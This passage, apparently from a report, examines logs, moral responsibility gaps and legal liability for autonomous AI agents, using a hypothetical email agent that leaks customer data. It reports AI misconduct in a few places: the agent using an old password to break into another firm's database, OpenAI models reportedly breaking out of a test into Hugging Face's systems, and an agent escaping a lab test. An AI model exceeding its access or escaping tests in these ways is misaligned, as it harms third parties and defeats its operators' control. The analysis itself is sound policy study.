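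The Gujarat experiment only partly answers Power, because smoke can be physically measured again by a second team. An agent's conduct is harder to check again, but it can be done. An auditor could compare a sample of log entries with the mail gateway's records, or plant test emails that the agent ought to refuse and see whether the log records them correctly. An audit with surprise checks like these would be much harder to turn into a ritual than one that inspected policies. The Gujarat results also suggest that regulators should care who selects and pays the auditor. OpenAI's arrangement with its assessors depends on the company's agreement.

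### Keeping logs without keeping everything

More detailed logs reveal more about people who never agreed to be in them. The hiring agent's records would include CVs, salaries and perhaps illnesses that applicants mentioned in passing. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, which conflicts with an auditor's preference for complete records kept indefinitely.

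On paper, the AI Act resolves the conflict in favour of data protection. The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Articles 19 and 26 applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" the law on personal data. But the GDPR recognises a legal duty to keep a log as a ground for keeping personal data, so the answer under each law depends on the other. A cautious company might keep every entry for exactly six months and then delete it. Neither law clearly forbids this, but it would leave an investigator without older entries.

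Litigation can override such a schedule. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that the conversations might contain evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, and it objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to users uninvolved in the case. A district judge upheld the order. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, though the court later made it hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

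The publishers had a reasonable point, since nobody can examine evidence that the other side has deleted. The users also had a reasonable point, because a company had told them their conversations would be deleted, and a court changed that in a dispute they weren't parties to. An agent's log can reveal more than a chat, because it may contain the contents of an inbox, including messages from people who have never used the agent.

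Separating the record of events from their contents is part of the answer. A company could keep the times, tools and approvals for years and the text of emails for months, with a longer period for anything connected to a reported incident, as German law does for cars. The encrypted copies in the Agent Flight Recorder would let a court open one event without opening the rest. This works when somebody knows which event matters, as the recipient of the leaked email does. The publishers suing OpenAI did not know which conversations would help them, so they asked for all of them.

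## Who is morally responsible for what an autonomous agent does?

An investigator with a complete log of the leaked email might still find nobody to blame. Perhaps the employee asked for an ordinary reply, the provider tested the agent, an administrator gave it the usual permissions, and none of them expected the agent to put private details in the message. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which someone has been harmed but no person seems to meet the conditions for blame.

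### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name. The argument has three premises:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. When a machine learns, neither its maker nor its operator has that knowledge of its particular actions, or that control over them.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.

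If all three premises are true, nobody deserves blame for what the machine does. Matthias argues only for the two about people. Others, including Robert Sparrow, have defended the one about machines. Sparrow argued in 2007 that punishing a robot makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

Matthias thinks the operating manual settles who is responsible for an ordinary machine's behaviour. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as directed accepts responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. No manual can settle responsibility for a machine that changes its own rules during use. In one of his examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but it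 could not have predicted that wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable however careful its programmers are. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

Unlike the lift, the email agent typically keeps the same model weights while it works, so the provider can test the version it sells. The provider can therefore foresee more than Matthias allows, although no tester can try every customer record the agent might read.

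His argument also requires unusually specific foresight. In a footnote, he dismisses statistical knowledge because it cannot guarantee that a given machine will not err. But people often deserve blame for risks whose victims they could not have identified, as when a haulage firm sends out lorries with worn brakes without knowing which one will crash. If the email company knew that its agent leaked data in one email per thousand and did nothing, it had enough foresight to be negligent.

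A log can affect who deserves blame, because a manager who has seen records of three leaks can't call the fourth unforeseeable. If keeping records would have been easy, a manager who chose not to know about the leaks is also at fault.

### Negligence, and what it leaves over

Tigard denies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine.

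A more familiar reply relies on negligence and the duties that come with a role. The provider has to test the agent, the administrator has to limit its permissions, and the manager must not give a reviewer more messages than one person can check. Anyone who neglects such a duty can deserve blame even if they did not foresee this particular email. Matthias allows for this reply, since he accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of its dangers.

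The reply works whenever somebody was careless, but not when everyone did their duty and the agent leaked the data anyway. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think society can accept such cases, as it does when a well-built bridge collapses, provided designers make the risk as low as technologically feasible. They want to protect each individual as well as reduce the total harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, respond that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with AI. They also worry that engineers would be judging their own profession, and point out that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide whether a doctor was negligent.

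Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When a choice is tragic because every option fails someone, handing it to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it. This might apply to an agent that allocates scarce hospital beds. It does not apply to the email, because nobody faced a tragic choice about whether to leak a customer's details.

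### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 that when many people contribute to a computer system, it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible for its failures. She called this the problem of many hands. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Investigators found programming errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and obscure error messages, and no single person had caused all of them.

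Nissenbaum listed three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Blaming the computer is even more tempting with agents, because they choose their own steps. "The agent sent it" is true of the leaked email, but it can stop people from asking who gave the agent access to the records. A log that lists the agent as the actor in every entry makes it easy to blame the agent. Records of delegation make this harder by connecting each action to the person who set the task.

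Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when many people contribute to a harm, the problem is an abundance of responsibility. By responsibility he means answerability, which is owing an explanation and justification to the people who were harmed. He holds that someone is answerable if they contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything right. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but he would be wrong to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only tell them that he took care and it still happened.

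By this test, the provider's engineers, the administrator, the manager and the employee may all be answerable for the email, without dividing the responsibility between them. Kiener holds that if two people each did enough to cause a harm on their own, each is fully answerable for it. Audita would grade each of these two people 1/2, but that grade measures causal involvement, while Kiener asks who owes an explanation. He allows that a smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer, or make it fairer to approach someone else first.

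Abundance creates a practical problem. The customer cannot question 40 people, and picking one of them would be arbitrary.

A defender of the gap could accept all this and still insist that nobody deserves blame. Kiener asks why anyone would still need blame once people reliably answer for harm, although he would keep it for when their answers reveal a fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that losing blame more generally would be worrying because it gives people an incentive to be careful and victims a legitimate target for their resentment. That is persuasive when someone was careless, but if nobody was, blame would have no carelessness to correct and the customer's resentment would fall on someone who had done nothing wrong.

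### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can undermine. A log helps with each in a different way.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Example with the email agent | What a log can supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, with no good excuse | A manager ignored earlier leaks | Evidence of what the manager knew and could have done |
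| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | The employee tells the customer why she used the agent and what it did | Facts about the agent's actions, but not the employee's reasons |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explaining their conduct to a forum | A benefits office used the agent, and a parliament asks about the leak | Evidence, if the parliament can obtain and understand it |
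| Active responsibility | Recognising and carrying out one's duties beforehand | The administrator restricts the agent's access | Warnings from earlier runs, if someone reads them |

They argue that a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Compensation without proof of fault might repay the customer, but it does not show who acted wrongly, and it gives no one a reason to correct careless work that happens to do no harm. Technical transparency is also limited, because specialists may be able to explain a complex system only after the event and with plenty of time, whereas blame depends on what people could have known beforehand. A perfect reconstruction of the leak might therefore show that nobody could have foreseen it.

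Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy includes a requirement called "tracing". For each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in designing or using it must understand what it can and cannot do. That person must also know that others may legitimately hold them responsible, and be capable of fulfilling that role. The email company could meet this condition if the manager who introduced the agent understood its weaknesses and had the authority to restrict it. The manager could then deserve blame for deciding to use it, even if nobody could explain how the model produced the email.

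This seems a better answer to Matthias than trying to predict every action, because the relevant choice is made while a person still has control. The company has to create that position before the agent starts work.

### Can someone accept responsibility in advance?

A company might try to ensure that someone is responsible for an agent's actions by having a senior person declare in advance that they will answer for them. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for autonomous weapons in 2015. A commander of high enough rank would accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did, including acts the commander neither caused nor could have foreseen. They called this "blank check" responsibility and made it a condition of holding the post. They compared it to a patient's consent to an operation, which they think transfers some responsibility for the outcome to the patient.

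Kiener objects that accepting blame does not make a person deserve it, because blame is a response to fault. Suppose a director of the email company signs a statement accepting responsibility for everything the agent does. If the director cut the testing budget recklessly, they deserve blame with or without the signature. If they took every reasonable precaution, signing does not put them at fault. A person can take on someone else's burden, such as a friend's debt, and the law sometimes imposes a duty to pay without fault, but volunteering to serve a friend's prison sentence does not make someone guilty of the crime.

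The objection is right about harms that were not the director's fault, but a declaration can still affect who is at fault later. If the director promises to review the agent's permissions every week and then doesn't, they have neglected a duty they might not otherwise have had. They can deserve blame for that neglect and for a leak the review would have prevented.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) starts from the principle that no one can make a promise on behalf of anyone or anything else. On that principle, a director can promise to review an agent's permissions, explain its failures and compensate customers, but cannot promise on the agent's behalf that it will never leak data.

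Kiener proposes that people take on answerability instead of blame, either before or after an agent causes harm. He compares this to a promise, which gives the other person a claim that they can press or waive. Whoever takes on answerability must have been involved in developing or using the agent, because an apology from a stranger would mean little to the person harmed.

One objection is that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. One reply draws on Kiener's account of abundance, in which many people are already answerable for the email before anyone declares responsibility. When one of them does, the customer can hold that person to account without choosing arbitrarily.

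Kiener concedes that nothing guarantees anyone will volunteer to do this, but a company can require it of whoever takes a certain job. He considers that fairer than requiring them to accept blame. *Mind the Gap: Autonomous Systems, the Responsibility Gap, and Moral Entanglement* (Goetze, 2022) argues that computing professionals have an ethical duty to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm.

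A declaration of this kind can give the customer someone who owes them an answer, but without evidence such as a log, the director may be able to do little more than apologise.

### The moral crumple zone

Companies can also assign responsibility for an automated system to someone who has little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only whether the system had signalled it to close. The operators misjudged what was happening and took much of the blame.

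In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself with an operator on board. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think holding only the operator responsible is too simple. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests to attract technology companies.

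The operator was still partly at fault. Video from inside the car was evidence of her inattention, since it showed her repeatedly looking down before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber could have checked how its operators behaved but rarely did so. Uber's failure to review such recordings was evidence that it was inattentive too.

An approval log can create a crumple zone in an office. Suppose the email company makes a reviewer approve every outgoing message, and she has to get through 2,400 in an eight-hour shift, or one every 12 seconds. Her screen shows the text of each email but not the records behind it, so she can't tell when the account details belong to someone else. After a leak, the log contains her name, the time and the word "approved". Anyone who reads only that entry will see her as the last person who could have prevented the harm.

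Burgess's theory could lead to the same conclusion, because it assigns responsibility to whoever accepts something from an earlier link in a chain, and the reviewer accepted the agent's draft. But Burgess also warns against the instinct to look for a human scapegoat. That warning is needed here because accepting the draft shows that the reviewer had control only if she had a real opportunity to reject it.

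A more detailed log could help clear a reviewer who approved an agent's mistaken message. The Agent Flight Recorder's approval field includes what the reviewer saw on the screen. The company could also record how long each message was open, how many she approved that hour, who set her target and what happened when she rejected a message. An investigator could then see that she had neither the information nor the time to catch the mistake, and would turn to the manager who designed the job. The same fields could count against a reviewer who had the relevant records on screen and five minutes to read them but clicked "approve" immediately.

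*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how people attribute responsibility and how they think they ought to. By that definition, the overworked reviewer's case is also a gap, even though the log contains a name. The company may have little reason to look further, because the short entry protects its managers.

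Before anything goes wrong, the company could test whether its reviewers have real control by planting 50 messages containing another customer's details in the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. If they stop only six, managers will know that the approval step offers little protection. Managers who then leave the workload and the screen unchanged will share the blame for the next leak, even if the approval field names a reviewer.

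## Who is liable in law when an agent causes harm?

Nobody can sue the agent, so a customer harmed by a leak has to find a person or company behind the agent and a legal rule that makes that party pay. A court can order a company to pay even if nobody in it deserves blame. It can also refuse compensation when somebody is plainly to blame, because the law does not cover that kind of harm or the customer cannot prove how it happened.

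### Negligence

A customer who sues in negligence must show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care and broke it, and that this caused harm of a kind the law compensates. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a company should not escape liability because nobody could have predicted what its agent would write in a particular message, since courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and exploded, burning a boy. The boy won because burns are a foreseeable danger of an oil lamp, even though the explosion was not foreseeable. Published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions, so Blycha and colleagues treat an agent's unpredictability as part of the risk a company takes on when it uses one.

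California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, such as evidence that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. A company that tested its agent thoroughly and had no warning of the harm might therefore have a defence.

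What counts as reasonable care depends partly on cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Take the invented figures for the email agent, which leaks data in one email per thousand at a cost of 2,000 euros each time. A check that halves the number of leaks lowers the probability by 0.0005, so P × L is 1 euro an email. By Hand's test, the company should install the check whether it costs 40 cents or 90 cents an email. A company that had merely promised to repay three quarters of each loss had no financial reason to buy the 90-cent check. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but they do weigh the burden of a precaution against the danger.

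The customer has to prove that the company was careless, but the company usually holds the evidence. A log showing three earlier leaks would help the customer a great deal, and without a log the customer may lose. US federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that should have preserved them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. This rule doesn't cover a company that never recorded approvals, because it has lost no records. A court could decide that running an agent without records is itself careless, but until courts regularly do so, negligence law gives companies some reason to record little.

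Even a customer with good evidence may recover nothing, because English and American courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss or for distress without injury, and the leak may have caused no other harm.

### When a principal answers for an agent

Employers usually have to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employers chose and supervised them carefully. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) examines how far the law governing people who act for others can apply to software. In that law, the principal is the person who gives the task, and the agent is the person who carries it out. The agent has authority to do what the principal instructs and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require.

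In one of their examples, a principal tells an agent to send a document overnight for up to $100. The instruction implies that the agent may choose the courier. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50. An instruction to answer a complaint would likewise imply authority to look up the complainant's order, but almost certainly not to quote private details from someone else's account.

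A human assistant who quoted those details might have to compensate the company, and this risk gives her a reason to be careful. But nobody can fine software, and it cannot agree to act for anyone. Riedl and Desai therefore distinguish software agents from legal agents, though they think agency law can still guide the design of software agents. For instance, people who deal with a human agent often need to know who the principal is. If the email agent didn't name the company it worked for, the recipient might not know whom to sue.

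A court can hold the company liable without this analogy by treating the email as the company's own act, as it would a letter from the company's printer. When courts do apply agency law to AI, the legal agent may be another firm. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, a company that can pay damages, had acted as an agent of the employers who used its AI screening tool.

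*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes starting with a "thin" identity that connects each AI agent to a responsible human. It argues that the law will also need a "thick" identity, which picks out agents with stable goals so that courts can hold the agents themselves accountable. That might one day deter an agent that had something to lose, but the customer would recover nothing from a judgment against today's email agent.

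A log of delegated authority is most useful here for deciding afterwards how to divide the loss. It can show whether the employee asked for the private details, the company's standing instructions allowed them, or the agent added them unprompted. The customer was not party to those instructions, and would have little reason to care how the details came to be included if the company had to pay in every case.

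### Why control is a poor test

Agency law often makes a principal's liability depend on control. Employers are liable for employees, whose work they direct, but usually not for independent contractors. The legal scholar Noam Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that this principle would create "dangerous perverse incentives" if courts applied it to AI, because operators could escape liability by failing to control their agents.

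Suppose two companies each use an agent to send 100,000 emails a year. Without review, each agent would leak private data 100 times, at a cost of 2,000 euros per leak. Company A pays 40,000 euros for a reviewer who stops half the leaks, while Company B lets its agent run unsupervised. If liability depends on control, A pays 140,000 euros for the reviewer and the 50 remaining leaks. B pays nothing, and its customers bear losses of 200,000 euros. If both companies are liable regardless of control, B pays the 200,000 euros, which is 60,000 more than A pays, so B has a good reason to hire a reviewer too.

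Using blame to decide liability has the same weakness. Kolt points out that designers and operators could each cite the agent's autonomy to excuse themselves. Where there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, they might all escape liability.

Kolt proposes two other criteria for allocating liability: how well each party could have prevented the harm, and what resources it has to remedy it. Courts would look at a party's access to information such as safety tests, its power to change the agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial means. In the email case, the provider has the test results and can retrain the model, while the company decides which records the agent may open. The employee who typed an ordinary request had little control over the model or the agent's access to records.

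The two criteria can favour different parties. The author of a free add-on might be able to fix a fault in an afternoon but unable to pay for one leak, whereas a large provider could pay for every leak but prevent none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accidents to argue that when several parties can each reduce a risk, exempting any of them from liability encourages that party to underinvest in prevention. It finds that the person who approves the last step is now exposed to liability while the designer of the memory or search system that caused the error is not, which is a legal form of Elish's moral crumple zone.

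Kolt's approach would also need to count information that a company could easily have gathered. Otherwise a company might avoid keeping a log so that it could later plead ignorance.

### The EU's rules on defective products

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Many agents may therefore not stay under the old rules for long.

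The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats an AI system's provider as its manufacturer, even if customers only use the system over the internet. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns businesses that a firm selling somebody else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. A company that builds an agent for its own use is a manufacturer too, but a company that buys an agent and uses it is not, unless it substantially modifies the agent first. If a faulty model made the agent defective, the model's maker may also be liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

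Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. Volunteers who publish an agent program may therefore not be liable for its defects, but a company that builds the program into a commercial product can be.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This closes much of the gap that Matthias described, at least for compensation. A manufacturer also cannot protect itself by listing every conceivable failure in the instructions. It is less clear how many mistakes the public must expect from an agent. An agent that wrongly deletes one folder in ten million tasks might not be defective.

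A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That time includes the period when the product was under the manufacturer's control, which normally continues while the manufacturer can still send updates. Finland does not allow this defence at all, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Germany keeps it for most products.

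### Family photos and company databases

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. The following cases show where the limits lie.

| What the agent does | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erases a family's only copy of its photos | Yes, if a defect caused it | The directive covers destroyed private data, including the cost of recovering it |
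| Erases the photos, but a free backup exists | Usually nothing to claim | The family has suffered no material loss |
| Erases a self-employed designer's folder of family and client pictures | Not for data used in the designer's work | The exclusion applies even if the use is only partly professional |
| Erases a firm's customer database | No | The data are professional, and a firm cannot claim |
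| Sends a person's savings to the wrong account | No | This is purely financial loss |
| Discloses private details in an email | No | A data leak is not destruction or corruption of data |
| Overheats a home boiler and injures someone | Yes, if a defect caused it | The directive covers personal injury |

The family could claim the cost of a data recovery service, but whether it could also claim for the photos' sentimental value depends on national law. The firm might lose a thousand times as much and have no claim under the directive, although it may have one under its contract with the provider. The leaked email falls outside the directive unless, for example, it causes the customer a medically recognised psychological injury.

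These exclusions matter a great deal for office agents, which mostly handle money, business records and personal information. The directive is better suited to agents that control machines or manage people's own files.

### How the directive deals with missing logs

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under the directive, once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present the evidence in an understandable form, so raw logs alone might not be enough.

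Suppose the family sues the maker of the agent that erased its photos.

| State of the log | Effect on the family's burden of proof |
| --- | --- |
| The maker discloses a full log | The family must prove a defect, and the log may do this for it or show that a parent ordered the deletion |
| The maker has a log but defies the court's order | The court presumes that the agent was defective |
| The law required a logging function and the agent has none | The court presumes a defect, if the requirement was meant to guard against this kind of damage |
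| Nobody kept a log and no law required one | The family must prove a defect, unless the court finds this excessively difficult |

In the last case, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may lower the standard of proof. The family then needs to show only that a defect was likely, and the court presumes it. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that claimants need not explain how the AI system works. The same rule can help the family prove that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would often need a good log to do so.

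A manufacturer therefore risks less by never keeping a log than by refusing to hand one over. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal. The presumption about missing logging functions comes from the preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, and it applies only if another law requires the function. The AI Act's logging duties have not yet begun and will cover only high-risk systems, which probably don't include an agent that tidies family photos. For most agents, a manufacturer that records nothing will therefore face only the rule on excessive difficulty.

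But keeping logs only briefly is also risky for the maker. People have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the liable company, with an outer limit in most cases of ten years after the product went on sale. A maker that keeps its logs for only six months could face a presumption of defect years later with nothing to rebut it. If the logs would have shown that a parent ordered the deletion, the maker has also lost evidence that might have reduced what it owes. Evidence that an outsider tricked the agent would not have helped in this way, because a third party's contribution does not reduce the maker's liability for a defect.

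### Late and uneven national laws

EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken initial steps and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the Bundestag passed its law in October and that the new rules start on 9 December. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

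A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot always read an old statute as covering software. The family might then have to sue the state for failing to write the directive into national law.

National laws may also differ in how much they help claimants. The preamble says that the presumptions should avoid reversing the burden of proof, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that Sweden interprets them as a reversal in practice. Sweden's draft requires claimants to seek disclosure before arguing that proof is excessively difficult, but Finland's draft does not. The directive does not define "plausibility", so judges must decide how much a claimant needs to know before asking for the log.

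The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022 for cases outside the directive, but withdrew it in 2025. This AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sued under national rules on fault by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. It might have helped, for example, a job applicant whom an agent rejected on discriminatory grounds.

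*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The new directive already treats the two alike if the AI injures someone or burns down their house. Her argument that liability should cover testing and development is stronger. The directive exempts manufacturers that prove they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so it may not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory test.

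### Data protection and consumer law

The best EU claim for the person whose details leaked is probably under the GDPR. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that the organisation holding the data must prove that its security was appropriate, and that fear of future misuse can count as damage. The person must still show that they suffered some damage beyond the breach itself.

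This leaves the company with a poor log much worse off than it would be under negligence law. To defend itself, it would have to show which records the agent could open, what checks ran and whether they worked. If it recorded none of this, it may be unable to meet the burden of proof even if its safeguards were good.

American consumer law relies more on regulators. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and only the FTC can enforce it, though many states have similar laws that consumers can use. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that companies are responsible for their agents under existing law. He objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He argued that nobody asks what should happen to a tool when it does what somebody told it to do.

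Zweifel-Keegan sees this as a marked change of emphasis. Two years earlier, Ferguson had dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought it wrong to punish a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool, and the FTC cancelled the order after he became chair. The two positions are compatible if liability depends on who used the tool, since Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, while a company that runs an agent is itself the user.

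Ferguson's analogy works less well for the leaked email, because nobody told the agent to include the private details. But the FTC does not need to show that anyone intended the leak. If the company advertised that its agent protected customers' privacy but lacked adequate safeguards, the claim could be deceptive. The FTC would be more likely to act on a pattern of leaks than on a single one. A log that reveals the pattern would help the FTC, as well as any manager who wanted to stop the leaks before the FTC acted.

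Blycha and colleagues report that the state of California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading public statements about safety.

### Crimes that require intent

Suppose the email agent could not find a customer's address, so it took a password from an old message and logged in to another firm's database. Alston & Bird (2026) observe that a person who knowingly breaks into another organisation's systems commits a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. But the employee asked only for a reply to a complaint, and the company never wanted the break-in. The agent chose to break in, and the law does not recognise it as a person with intentions.

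In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without direct human instruction. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether OpenAI could be liable under the Act. The difficulty is that the Act applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to the acts of agents.

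Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law might leave nobody liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this remark from a Bloomberg article. The warning applies more to criminal law than to civil law, because the firm whose database the agent entered could still sue the email company for negligence. The firm would have to prove carelessness and a kind of loss that courts compensate.

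A missing log generally helps the defendant in a criminal case, because the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. A good log could show that an employee told the agent to use any password it found. It could also show that managers had read about two earlier break-ins and let the agent continue, though a court might find that this proved only recklessness, not intent. A reasoning trace in which the agent noted that it had no permission would not show what any human intended.

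### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new regulation. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. Liability would be a weak guarantee if Ohm and Weil are right about the gaps in existing law. Two proposals in Congress would address those gaps in different ways.

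| | Hawley-Murphy bill | Trahan's CLAIM Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm covered | Hacking by AI agents | Harm to third parties from AI |
| Who could be liable | Operators and developers | Developers |
| What the accuser must show about their conduct | Operator: knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developer: lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack | No lack of reasonable care |
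| Type of liability | Criminal and civil | Civil |
| Status in October 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Draft |

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the bill's two tests. The test for developers largely avoids the intent problem because it covers what they should have known. The test for operators still depends on knowledge, so an operator that paid little attention to its agent might be safer than one that read the logs. Hawley's stance puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

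Representative Lori Trahan's proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, so records of its testing would matter less. The claimant would still need evidence that the AI had caused the harm. The Hawley-Murphy bill would not apply to the leaked email because nobody hacked anything. Trahan's proposal might give the customer a claim against the provider if its final text covers privacy, but it would not apply to a company that had only used the agent.

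A third approach would settle how ordinary product law applies to AI, which American courts have not done consistently. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would let private parties and attorneys general sue developers over defective design or failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Shapira and colleagues describe another possibility from legal scholarship, unjust enrichment, under which a court could make a developer give up profits it earned unfairly at others' expense. They note that no established doctrine yet covers the failures of autonomous agents.

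These proposals change what claimants must prove more than what companies must record. A House bill on "kill switches" for AI, however, would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights, according to Rep. Lieu's office. With the weights, investigators could replay an incident even after the company had replaced the model.

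## What does a company's statement about liability change?

The email company and the provider of its model can each state in their terms, contracts and advertisements who pays for harm the agent causes, rather than leave the question to legislators and courts. How much the statement changes depends on whom it binds. Someone who clicks "I agree" may give up some claims, but a contract can't normally take rights away from people who never agreed to it, and an agent's victims are often outsiders.

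| What the company does | Example for the email agent | Effect on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
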